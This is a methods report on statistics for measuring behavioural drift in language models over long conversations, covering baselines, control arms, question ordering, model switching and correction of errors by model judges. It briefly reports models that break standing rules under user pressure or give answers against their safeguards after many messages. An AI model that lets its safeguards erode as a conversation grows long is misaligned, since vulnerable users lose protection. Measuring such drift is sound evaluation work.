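# Statistical methods for measuring behavioural drift across long conversations

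## What counts as drift and what data it produces

Behavioural drift is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from the conversation it is in. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a small example in which a user asked a chatbot to begin every reply with the letter r and to stay under 200 words. The first reply began with r, but the fourth and tenth did not.

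The same pattern can have more serious consequences. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates for recognising risk that emerges over time. Testing whether such updates work is partly a statistical problem, and one conversation provides little evidence. A model that broke the letter rule at random half the time, regardless of turn, would still produce the sequence kept, broken, broken in one conversation out of eight.

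A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A trajectory is the ordered series of turn-level measurements from one conversation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example in which LLaMA-3.1-8B had to rewrite a passage in 100 to 130 words. Its four replies were 118, 170, 160 and 125 words long, and the last came after a reminder. If we code a violation of the word limit as 1 and compliance as 0, the trajectory is 0, 1, 1, 0.

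Drift is a change in the model's behaviour caused by the conversation so far, compared with a stated reference. A model that breaks a rule at 10% of turns throughout a conversation has a fault, but it has not drifted. A decline in performance is not always drift either, because the questions themselves may get harder over tens of turns, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) points out. Drift concerns what the model does, which can differ from what it can recall. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) examined 79 failures to keep a standing instruction, and in 70 of them the model could still state the instruction when asked.

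Drift in this sense happens within one conversation, but providers also change models between conversations while keeping the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost and infrastructure as reasons, and notes that users often get no notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes. An analyst who runs the long conversations in one month and the comparison runs in the next may therefore mistake a model update for drift.

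A model switch in the middle of a conversation is worse, because it looks just like drift in the data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also has a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering in its place on roughly 8% of tasks. The precautions are to fix the model version where the provider allows it, store any model identifier returned with each reply, and run the arms of an experiment at the same time.

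In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Averaging over 200 conversations, they found that LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its opening instructions within eight rounds (what this report calls turns). They also noted that no single conversation can yield a statistically significant result.

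Later results are less uniform. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal activations of three open models over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply's activations much better than it predicted how far they had moved since the previous reply, so some apparent accumulated drift may be a reaction to the latest message. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them small or mid-sized, over 50 turns and found that accuracy on a single standing rule fell by 26% on average. Zhu and Yuan tested seven newer models up to turn 12, and six of them stayed between 88% and 100% at every depth tested. Any drift in models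 like those is likely to be only a few points, and a careless comparison can produce a difference of about that size by accident.

### Three references

The easiest reference to obtain is the behaviour at turn 1, because comparing later turns with it requires no extra runs. However, the question at turn 20 is usually different from the question at turn 1, so the comparison mixes the effect of the conversation history with the effect of the question. It also misses any change that happened before the first measurement.

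A fixed model can serve as the reference instead of the first turn. At each turn, Dongre and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same history as the model under test and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ q log(q/p), where q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is GPT-4.1's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Both models receive the same hard questions, which removes part of the problem with using the first turn. But Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that another reference model could give other estimates, and any drift the two models share will tend to cancel out. It is also unclear how stable GPT-4.1 is. Its divergence from itself is below 0.05 in one passage of the paper but settles at 1.8 among the fitted values, though both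 are small compared with the 15 to 20 of the Llama models on the same task.

The reference closest to the definition is the same question asked without the history. *AMEL* (2026) has a model judge an item straight after the system prompt, then judge the same item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. The runs without earlier turns form a control arm, a matched set in which the suspected cause of drift is absent. Control arms require extra runs, and a study still needs to specify which parts of the history it removes. Şenol removed only the model's own earlier replies and kept the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini then solved 43 of 48 sharded maths problems, compared with 33 when its replies were left in.

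The choice of baseline can decide whether a study finds drift. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a 1,242-turn coding session at 12 positions and asked the copies side questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. After meaningless filler of the same length, the model said it had no preference; after the real session, it picked Python. On a 0-to-3 scale for assistant-like manner, replies after the real session averaged 0.72 points lower than replies after filler, and they were lower at all 12 positions. A researcher who compared only the first and last measured positions could easily report a stable model, even though the comparison with filler shows a large shift from the earliest measurement.

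*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) shows a sharper disagreement between reference points, though on weaker evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.331 at turn 1 and 0.333 at turn 5, so it barely changed from the first turn. When the model was given the same questions repeatedly in fresh contexts, the mismatch fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second repeat, and the conversation looks harmful by comparison. Harshavardhan concludes that the conversation suppressed a natural improvement. This is hard to accept, because fresh contexts share nothing and a second repeat therefore cannot benefit from the first. A fall that large suggests a problem with how the study measured confidence, or with its use of only 15 questions.

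### The table of turns, with an invented example

Whatever the reference, the raw data form a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each turn. The table for the single-rule test of Canaverde and colleagues has 200 rows and 50 columns. The smaller table below is invented, so that different methods can be applied to the same data with the true violation rate known in advance. It has 100 conversations of 20 turns, with a 1 wherever the reply violates a rule. The true violation rate at turn t is 5 + 0.5 × (t − 1) per cent, so it rises from 5% at the first turn to 14.5% at the last.

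| Invented data | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | … | Turn 19 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Conversation 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | … | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Each row is a trajectory, and the average of a column is the violation rate at that turn. On average, the table has 195 violations in 2,000 turns. They cluster in some rows because the invented example has a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, so two turns from the same conversation are more alike than turns from different conversations. Near the middle of a conversation, where the violation rate is about 10%, a conversation with a violation at one turn has roughly a 37% chance of a violation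 at a neighbouring turn, compared with about 7% for a conversation without one.

This kind of clustering occurs in real data. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with older adults, in which 455 of 4,338 assistant turns showed some form of drift. If those turns had fallen at random, about two-thirds of the sessions would have contained at least one, but only 160 (36%) did. Real tables are also ragged because conversations differ in length. *StateWise* (2026) reports the share of rules that Llama-3.1-8B followed for turns up to turn 8, but its 240 trajectories contain only 1,438 turns, about six each, so the figures for the last turns are based on fewer conversations than those for the first.

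A few lines of code can fill a cell by checking a reply's first letter or word count. To score tone, persona or whether advice was safe, most studies use a judge, a language model that scores another model's replies. Judges also make errors. Where there is no rule to score, a cell can hold an embedding, a vector that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) turned each reply in a 20-turn debate into 384 numbers, so a trajectory is a path through a 384-dimensional space. In debates between copies of the same model, the paths for different models began in a shared region and ended in separate ones.

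Suppose one run of 100 conversations in the invented example gives 5 violations at turn 1 and 15 at turn 20. Another 100 conversations would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from batch to batch. For a share p of n independent conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.6 percentage points at turn 20. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 8% to 22%, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 batches out of 100.

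The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. For 5 against 15, it would be about 0.02 if the two counts came from separate sets of conversations, but they do not, and a proper test has to allow for that. A small p-value does not give the size of the change, and it is not the probability that the model is stable.

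These quantities can change how a published result should be interpreted. Zhu and Yuan report a clear late decline in only one model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose share of acceptable replies fell from 64% at turn 3 to 54% at turn 12. They used 125 probes per model, or 25 at each depth. If the probes are independent, the standard error of that 10-point fall is about 14 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 17. Matching the scenarios across depths might narrow the interval, but the decline is not clear from these numbers.

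### Questions an analyst may ask

"Does the model drift?" is too loose to test. It covers at least five questions, and each calls for its own method.

| Question | Method | Truth in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Is late behaviour different from early behaviour? | Per-turn tests against the start | Yes, by 9.5 points at turn 20 |
| How fast does it change? | Trend and time-series models, which estimate a slope | 0.5 points per turn |
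| When does the first failure come? | Survival models | Depends on how violations cluster |
| At which turn did it shift? | Change detectors | At no single turn; the rise is gradual |
| Does it level off or recover? | Trend models with a bend, time-series models with a resting level, or embedding trajectories | Neither, within 20 turns |

The same data set can support a firm yes to one of these questions without supporting a yes to another. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that five kinds of reminder all slowed a model's loss of its persona, compared with 200 control conversations. Yet a strict test at each checkpoint found no difference from the control at the first two checkpoints. The reminders changed the slope, so the difference from the control took time to grow large enough to detect.

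A slope can also suggest gradual drift when the change was abrupt. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) follows Gemini Flash-Lite through five turns of pressure from a user. The share of runs that broke a constraint the model could still recall rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% by turn 5. A straight line between the first and last figures gives a rise of about 11 points per turn, but 36.8 of the 44.7 points came between turns 1 and 2. Change detectors are designed to find this kind of step.

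Dongre and colleagues found that divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a steady level, though their conversations were short (eight turns in the rewriting task). In the care sessions, drift was most frequent in the later middle of the conversation for five of the six session types, and neither a straight line nor a plateau fits that pattern well.

Recovery seems to depend on what changes. Canaverde and colleagues found that when a new rule replaced the old one, the models they tested returned to their first-turn accuracy, then often declined faster than before. A reset did less in *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), where users had pressed a wrong answer on the model. A gap of 0.303 remained after the reset, compared with −0.007 after a neutral history of the same length.

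## Separating drift from changes in the questions and the user

A model's scores can fall over a conversation without any drift. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. The conversation history may have made its answers worse, but the follow-ups may also have been harder than the opening questions. The mix of patients changes as well, because all 238 conversations reach the second follow-up but only 40 reach the fifth. This drop-out cannot explain the fall up to the second follow-up, but it could affect the average scores after that.

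The difference between late and early behaviour therefore has two parts. Let v(q, h) be the violation rate on question q after history h, and v(q, ∅) the rate on the same question with no history. Then

v(q₂₀, h) − v(q₁, ∅) = [v(q₂₀, h) − v(q₂₀, ∅)] + [v(q₂₀, ∅) − v(q₁, ∅)]

On the right-hand side, the first bracket is drift and the second is the difference between the two questions. The invented example assumes that without the history the model would break the rule 5% of the time at every turn, so the whole 9.5-point rise is drift. If the model would break the rule 11% of the time on the turn-20 question without the history, drift would account for only 3.5 points, but the table of turns would look the same.

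A change of topic can also look like drift. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues tracked, the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply's activations were, and emotional disclosures moved the models away from their usual persona. If users disclose more emotion as a conversation goes on, this measure will fall even if the model would have answered the same message the same way at turn 1.

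Users also react to what the model writes. A vague answer may lead the user to rephrase, lose patience or give up, so the model's next reply responds to a different message. Simulated users add another problem because they are language models too. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), the same GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6 on maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 when the user was a small model trained on real users' messages. Simulated users can also stop acting as the user. When the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o kept to the user's role in only 39% of tests and otherwise tried to answer the question itself.

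A late fall in the assistant's score could therefore come from a change in the simulated user. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to the 2024 experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues. That experiment had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, which mixes the effect of conversation length with the effect of the two models influencing each other.

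### Scripted users

The simplest remedy is to write all the user's messages in advance. If two models then differ at turn 12, the user's behaviour cannot be the reason. But a script doesn't control for difficulty, since its twelfth question may still be harder than its first. It also makes the conversation less realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes conversations with pre-written messages as unnatural and shallow. Scripted messages can also stop making sense, as when the user writes "go with your second suggestion" but the model has made only one.

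Simulated users with fixed instructions are more realistic, but they don't keep the user's messages constant. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulator, prompts and settings for every model under test, but the simulator adapts its messages to each model's replies. This design is reasonable for finding out which model does better with a certain kind of user, but poor for finding out whether the history changed a model's response to a given message, because the messages differ.

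A compromise is to record a conversation and replay it. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let a simulated user talk to a model, then replayed the user's messages while changing the model's earlier replies. They note that this leaves out any change in what the user would have written next. That matters when the user's reaction contributes to the failure. For example, a cold reply to someone in distress may prompt a more desperate message, which the model then handles badly. A replay measures only the effect of the history on the model, so including the user's reaction requires letting the user respond freely in both arms and comparing whole conversations.

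### The same question at different turns

Asking the same questions at several depths in a conversation keeps their difficulty constant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and attached the same test questions at every cut. Seven models playing eight fictional characters gradually lost their characters' traits, especially when users gave them tasks instead of interviewing them in character. The models also refused harmful requests more often late in the dialogue, and their refusal rate moved towards that of the same models without a character. In the task dialogues, the quality of answers to general instructions fell in later rounds with or without a character, so the loss of the persona cannot fully explain that decline.

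A question asked inside a conversation may influence everything that follows, so Ding and colleagues put their side questions to copies of a coding session and discarded each copy afterwards. The questions began with an instruction to set the coding task aside, so the results describe how the model behaves after an abrupt change of subject and may not apply to the user's next ordinary request.

When the test was extended from one session to 57, the gap between real coding sessions and meaningless filler was already present at the first measured position and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts. The model therefore seems to react to having real coding work in its context rather than to a slow build-up over one particular session. The size and sign of the average gap depended on which model was the judge.

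Repeated questions also need a baseline for random variation. *SPASM* (2026) asks fixed questions at set turns and measures how far each answer is from the one the model gave before the conversation. This distance can be above zero without drift, because two answers to the same question usually differ a little.

Harshavardhan's repeats in fresh contexts were meant to measure such variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032 over the conversation and by 0.004 over the repeats. However, the later turns of the conversation asked the model to elaborate or explain its reasoning, while the repeats asked the original question again. The two arms therefore differ in both their questions and their history, although the control should have removed the difference in questions.

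### Shuffled questions

If each conversation has its questions in a random order, every turn gets the same mix of easy and hard questions on average. A balanced Latin square achieves this exactly with a small number of orders. Qing, Mao and Gong (2026), in *StochasT*, use one to test models on series of questions about an image. Each question appears once in every position and comes directly after every other question exactly once. For four questions A to D, these orders work:

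| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

The invented example has 20 turns, so it would need 20 orders, with five of its 100 conversations in each. An odd number of questions requires either twice as many orders as questions or a dummy question to make the number even. Qing and colleagues added a dummy question. The square balances only the influence of the immediately preceding question, so some imbalance can remain if a question affects replies three turns later.

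Shuffling works only if the questions make sense in any order, and many real ones do not. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify later user messages in real chats and found that 36.4% were largely self-contained. Shuffling could disrupt most of the others. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) keeps the parts of each task in a logical order because scrambling alone may make a model fail.

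### Matched difficulty

When the order has to stay fixed, researchers can measure difficulty in advance and control it at each turn. Şenol did this in 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory protocols and project milestones. Each user message reports events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asks a question with one exact answer, which a program computes. The messages have 12 levels of difficulty, and each step up changes one feature, such as the number of events. Before the main experiment, Şenol gave each model single questions and chose levels by how often it answered correctly, such as 75% to 92% of the time for the easy range. This keeps scores away from 0% and 100%, where further changes are hard to see.

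GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues, six for each of five difficulty schedules. Two schedules kept the difficulty constant, and the other three changed it at set turns. With the full history, all three models had an accuracy of about 0.6 in the first five turns and about 0.1 after turn 20. Accuracy also dropped in dialogues where every question was easy, so harder questions cannot be the reason. When Şenol compared questions of the same level within a dialogue, accuracy was 0.118 lower in the second half than in the first. That figure understates the loss because most of it came before turn 20.

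In another arm, the model saw only the current message and a verified summary of the state so far, such as each warehouse's stock. Accuracy stayed high and followed the difficulty schedule.

| Şenol's 100-turn dialogues | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, turns 1–5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Full history, turns 6–20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Full history, turns 21–100 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
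| Verified summary, turns 21–100 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The summary shortens the context at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, removes the model's earlier replies, and supplies a correct state. Any of these changes could explain the gap. Şenol did not run these dialogues with the user's messages alone, so the cause is still unknown.

The matching also covers only the question and the events in the current message. To work out a warehouse's stock from the full history, a model may have to combine many more deliveries and transfers at turn 80 than at turn 5. Someone reading all the messages for the first time would face the same extra work. Some of the collapse may therefore be due to a harder task rather than drift.

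The three models are not current either. Şenol tried a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but it did too well on the hardest levels to fit the design. The speed of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### Control arms

A control arm estimates the first bracket in the equation above, but what it measures depends on what the model sees instead of the full history:

| What the model sees before the question | What differs from the full history |
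|---|---|
| Nothing | The user's earlier messages, the model's replies and the length |
| The user's messages only | The model's replies, the length and the position of each message |
| The user's messages, with a short placeholder for each reply | The content and length of the replies |
| The user's messages, with filler as long as each reply | The content of the replies |
| The user's messages, with another model's replies | The author of the replies, and so their content, style and length |

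Some questions can't be answered without the conversation history. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studies tasks in which the user may revise a requirement partway through. The control puts the task into a single message with the same requirements in force. A revised task that is harder in itself will also be harder in the single message, so the remaining difference comes from spreading the task over a conversation. However, few users would write a specification as tidy as the one in the control.

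Şenol's other experiment, which removed only the model's replies, used 48 maths problems. The user revealed each problem in four to nine pieces, one per turn. By the last turn, the arms with and without the replies contained the same facts and the same question, so neither the problem's difficulty nor the user's behaviour could cause a difference between them.

| Share of problems solved | Without own replies | With own replies | Difference (95% interval) |
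|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.688 | 0.208 (0.063 to 0.354) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.958 | 0.854 | 0.104 (0.000 to 0.208) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.354 | 0.063 | 0.292 (0.146 to 0.438) |

When its earlier replies stayed in the context, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for information after the user had supplied all of it. The instructions may have contributed, because they required every reply to end with either an answer or a statement that the model needed more information. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so the experiment measures the net effect of keeping them rather than the effect of their content alone.

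Jinnan Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison with six kinds of task and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting a task over several turns lowered the models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224 compared with stating it in one message. Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the final score by only 0.027 on average, so the models' replies seem to account for a small part of the loss. The same change raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

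The effect on maths was surprisingly small compared with Şenol's results. Both studies took their maths problems from Laban and colleagues' *Lost in Conversation*, so the difference probably comes from the models or the instructions.

Reply length does not seem to explain the effect. In 264 of the conversations, Jinnan Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

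They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations selected because they had gone badly, and in 63.7% of these at least one replacement improved the result. That share may overestimate how often a single reply does damage, because rerunning a failed conversation sometimes produces a success by luck. Of 60 replacements that the researchers ran three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time. A control arm that reruns the original history unchanged would show how many of the improvements were due to luck.

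Huang and colleagues also used 350 real conversations, since problems that arrive in pieces are unusual. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2, with five versions of the conversation history, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered reply quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. On the split maths problems, accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed the models' own replies, which agrees with Şenol.

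They also looked for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from an earlier reply, and a judge flagged 104 of 729 turns. When they replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the context. The test supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because an error counted only if it came from an earlier reply, and such an error can hardly occur once that reply is gone. The comparison by Jinnan Li and colleagues is better evidence on length because it scores the final answer, regardless of where an error came from.

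### Histories written by another model

Instead of removing the model's replies, a study can replace them with another model's. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply except the last and a different model write the last one. They tested all 81 combinations of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. For each conversation e, they compared the switched run with one in which the final model had written everything:

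δ(e) = score with A's replies, then B − score with B throughout

Both runs use the same user messages and final question, so any difference between them comes from the earlier replies or from random variation between runs. Pairing the runs also ensures that hard conversations appear in both arms rather than only one.

One benchmark, in which the user adds formatting rules over three turns, tested the effect of switching models partway through the conversation. The largest gain in success rate was for GPT-5-nano, which did 13.1 points better after replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own. The largest drop was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did 7.6 points worse after replies by GPT-5-nano. Of the 72 combinations of two different models, 18 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, whereas about four would be expected by chance. Some of the gain may not reflect a change in the final model's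 behaviour, because the score also depends on how well the earlier model followed the first rules.

The other benchmark, ten questions about a passage, avoids some of this difficulty because it scores only the last answer. The passage stays in the context, so the final model can always check it. The effects were smaller, but 16 of the 72 intervals still excluded zero. The largest loss was 4.5 points, for DeepSeek-v3.2 after replies by GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the final model sometimes sticks to earlier answers when it should recheck the passage.

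The average effect of switching models can be approximated as μ + α + β, where μ is the overall average, α depends on the model that wrote the history and β depends on the model that continues it. This formula explained about 70% of the variation between combinations on the passage questions and 74% on the formatting rules. A provider that switches models during conversations could therefore estimate roughly how a new combination will behave without testing every pair, provided it records which model wrote each turn.

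Giving every model the same recorded history makes the comparison between models fairer, but most of the models are then continuing a conversation that contains another model's replies. Huang and colleagues used the replies already in the chat logs for their main experiment. When they used each model's own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often did about as well as keeping the full history. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on a session recorded with Claude and acknowledge that they did not test how those models drift in their own conversations. Testing this would require a separate history for each model, generated with the same user messages if the task allows it.

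## Scoring turns with a language-model judge

All of these comparisons depend on the numbers in the table of turns. When a judge supplies them, some of the apparent drift may come from the judge instead of the model under test.

### Noise, bias and errors that change with the turn

A judge is noisy if it gives different verdicts on the same reply when asked twice. It is biased if it keeps making the same mistake, such as treating every blunt reply as rude. Errors that are equally common at every turn can make real drift look smaller, but errors can make drift appear where there is none only if they become more or less common as the conversation goes on.

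A judge's error rate can change over a conversation even if its bias stays the same. If a model's replies become blunter over 20 turns without becoming ruder, a judge that scores bluntness as rudeness will make more mistakes at turn 20 than at turn 1.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let θ be the true violation rate at some turn. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of compliant replies that it passes. Its flags are a mixture of detected violations and false alarms:

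observed rate = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ

The observed rate is therefore a linear function of the true rate, with slope Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are independent of the truth.

Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 at every turn, so J is 0.87. The true rise of 9.5 points then appears as 9.5 × 0.87 = 8.3 points. The other rows of the table show what happens when the judge's accuracy changes but the model does not drift.

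| Invented example, turn 1 to turn 20 | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift, steady judge | 5% to 14.5% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 7.4% to 15.6% |
| No drift, more false alarms | 5% | 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.92 | 7.4% to 12.1% |
| No drift, more missed violations | 5% | 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.97 | 7.4% to 5.9% |

If the judge's specificity falls by five percentage points, the measured violation rate shows a false rise half as large as the real one. A much larger fall in sensitivity has little effect, because only 5% of replies are violations and any of the other 95% can cause a false alarm. Sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.33 by turn 20 to hide the real drift on its own.

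A control arm gives some protection against judge error. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms at turn 20, the observed gap between the arms is J times the true gap, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a model that has not drifted will show no gap. This protection can fail if the judge reads the whole conversation in one arm and a single question in the other, because its error rates may then differ between the arms.

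### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At turn 20 in the first row of the table, this gives (0.156 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.145, which is the true rate.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a calibration sample, a set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the calibration sample and the test data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Over 10,000 repetitions, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.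 Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it, except at a few values of the true rate where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of judged replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant replies and violations in the calibration sample. With 100 conversations, perfect labels would give a standard error of 3.5 points at turn 20. With the judge and a calibration sample of 150 compliant replies and 50 violations, it is 4.4 points.

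Sometimes the judge adds little to the human labels used to calibrate it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Compared with the plain average of the human labels, none of the judges lowered the variance, even with unlimited judged data. In the invented example, the same formula shows that unlimited judging at turn 20 has the same effect as having about two and a half times as many human labels. At turn 1, where violations are rare, it has the same effect as having only about 12% more.

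The correction remains valid when the true violation rate changes, which makes it attractive for measuring drift. However, it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test data as on the calibration sample. If specificity has fallen to 0.92 by turn 20 and the analyst still uses 0.97, the correction turns the observed 12.1% into 10.5%. The false rise is then 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.75 before the correction.

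Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in comparisons between two models. When both models share one calibration but the judge is more accurate on one than the other, the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J. In one simulation, the true gap was 5 points and J was 0.3 for the first model. The corrected comparison became more biased than the raw one once J reached 0.6 for the second model.

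Fiedler also had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions. In mathematics, J differed fairly little between the two models' answers. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one case, this severe mismatch made the corrected comparison confidently favour the wrong model. Comparing early and late replies could produce the same error if they differ as much as the two models' answers did, though Fiedler did not test this.

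Prediction-powered inference is an alternative. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration sample to the judge's observed rate. If the sample comes only from turn 1, this shifts every turn by the same amount and leaves the apparent rise in the invented example at 8.3 points. If each stage of the conversation has its own sample, the method can correct each one without dividing by J. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version with separate calibration for each model stayed reliable even when the judge was poor.

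### Why a judge's errors may depend on the turn

A judge's earlier verdicts may influence its later ones. *AMEL* tested 12 models in 84,088 calls and found that a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts moved the next verdict about five percentage points in the same direction on average. The shift was as large after five earlier verdicts as after 50. If a judge scores a conversation from beginning to end in one context, this effect would mainly make the scores for the first few turns differ from the rest, which could look like early drift followed by a plateau.

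An earlier verdict can also push the next one in the opposite direction. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no influence, because accepting one of the 30 proposals leaves fewer acceptable ones to come next. The rest of the gap suggests that the judge contrasts each proposal with the one before it.

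Scoring all 20 turns in one prompt creates a similar problem, because each reply's position in the prompt then matches its turn number. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models grade 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers, although overall agreement with human labels barely changed. With four larger models, reshuffling changed 6% to 15% of the decisions.

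When only the order of the other items in a batch changed, 4.0% of decisions in the first position changed, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other positions tested. A judge that reads a conversation in order always scores turn 1 in the first position, so the reference is scored under different conditions from the later turns. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B returned "true" more often when it checked several criteria together instead of separately, and that the size of the change depended on the criterion's position in the list.

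Scoring one reply per call in a fresh context fixes both problems. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and note that caching the shared instructions avoids most of the extra cost. The calls should also run in random order across turns, conversations and arms, so that if the provider updates the judge halfway through the scoring, the update affects early and late turns equally.

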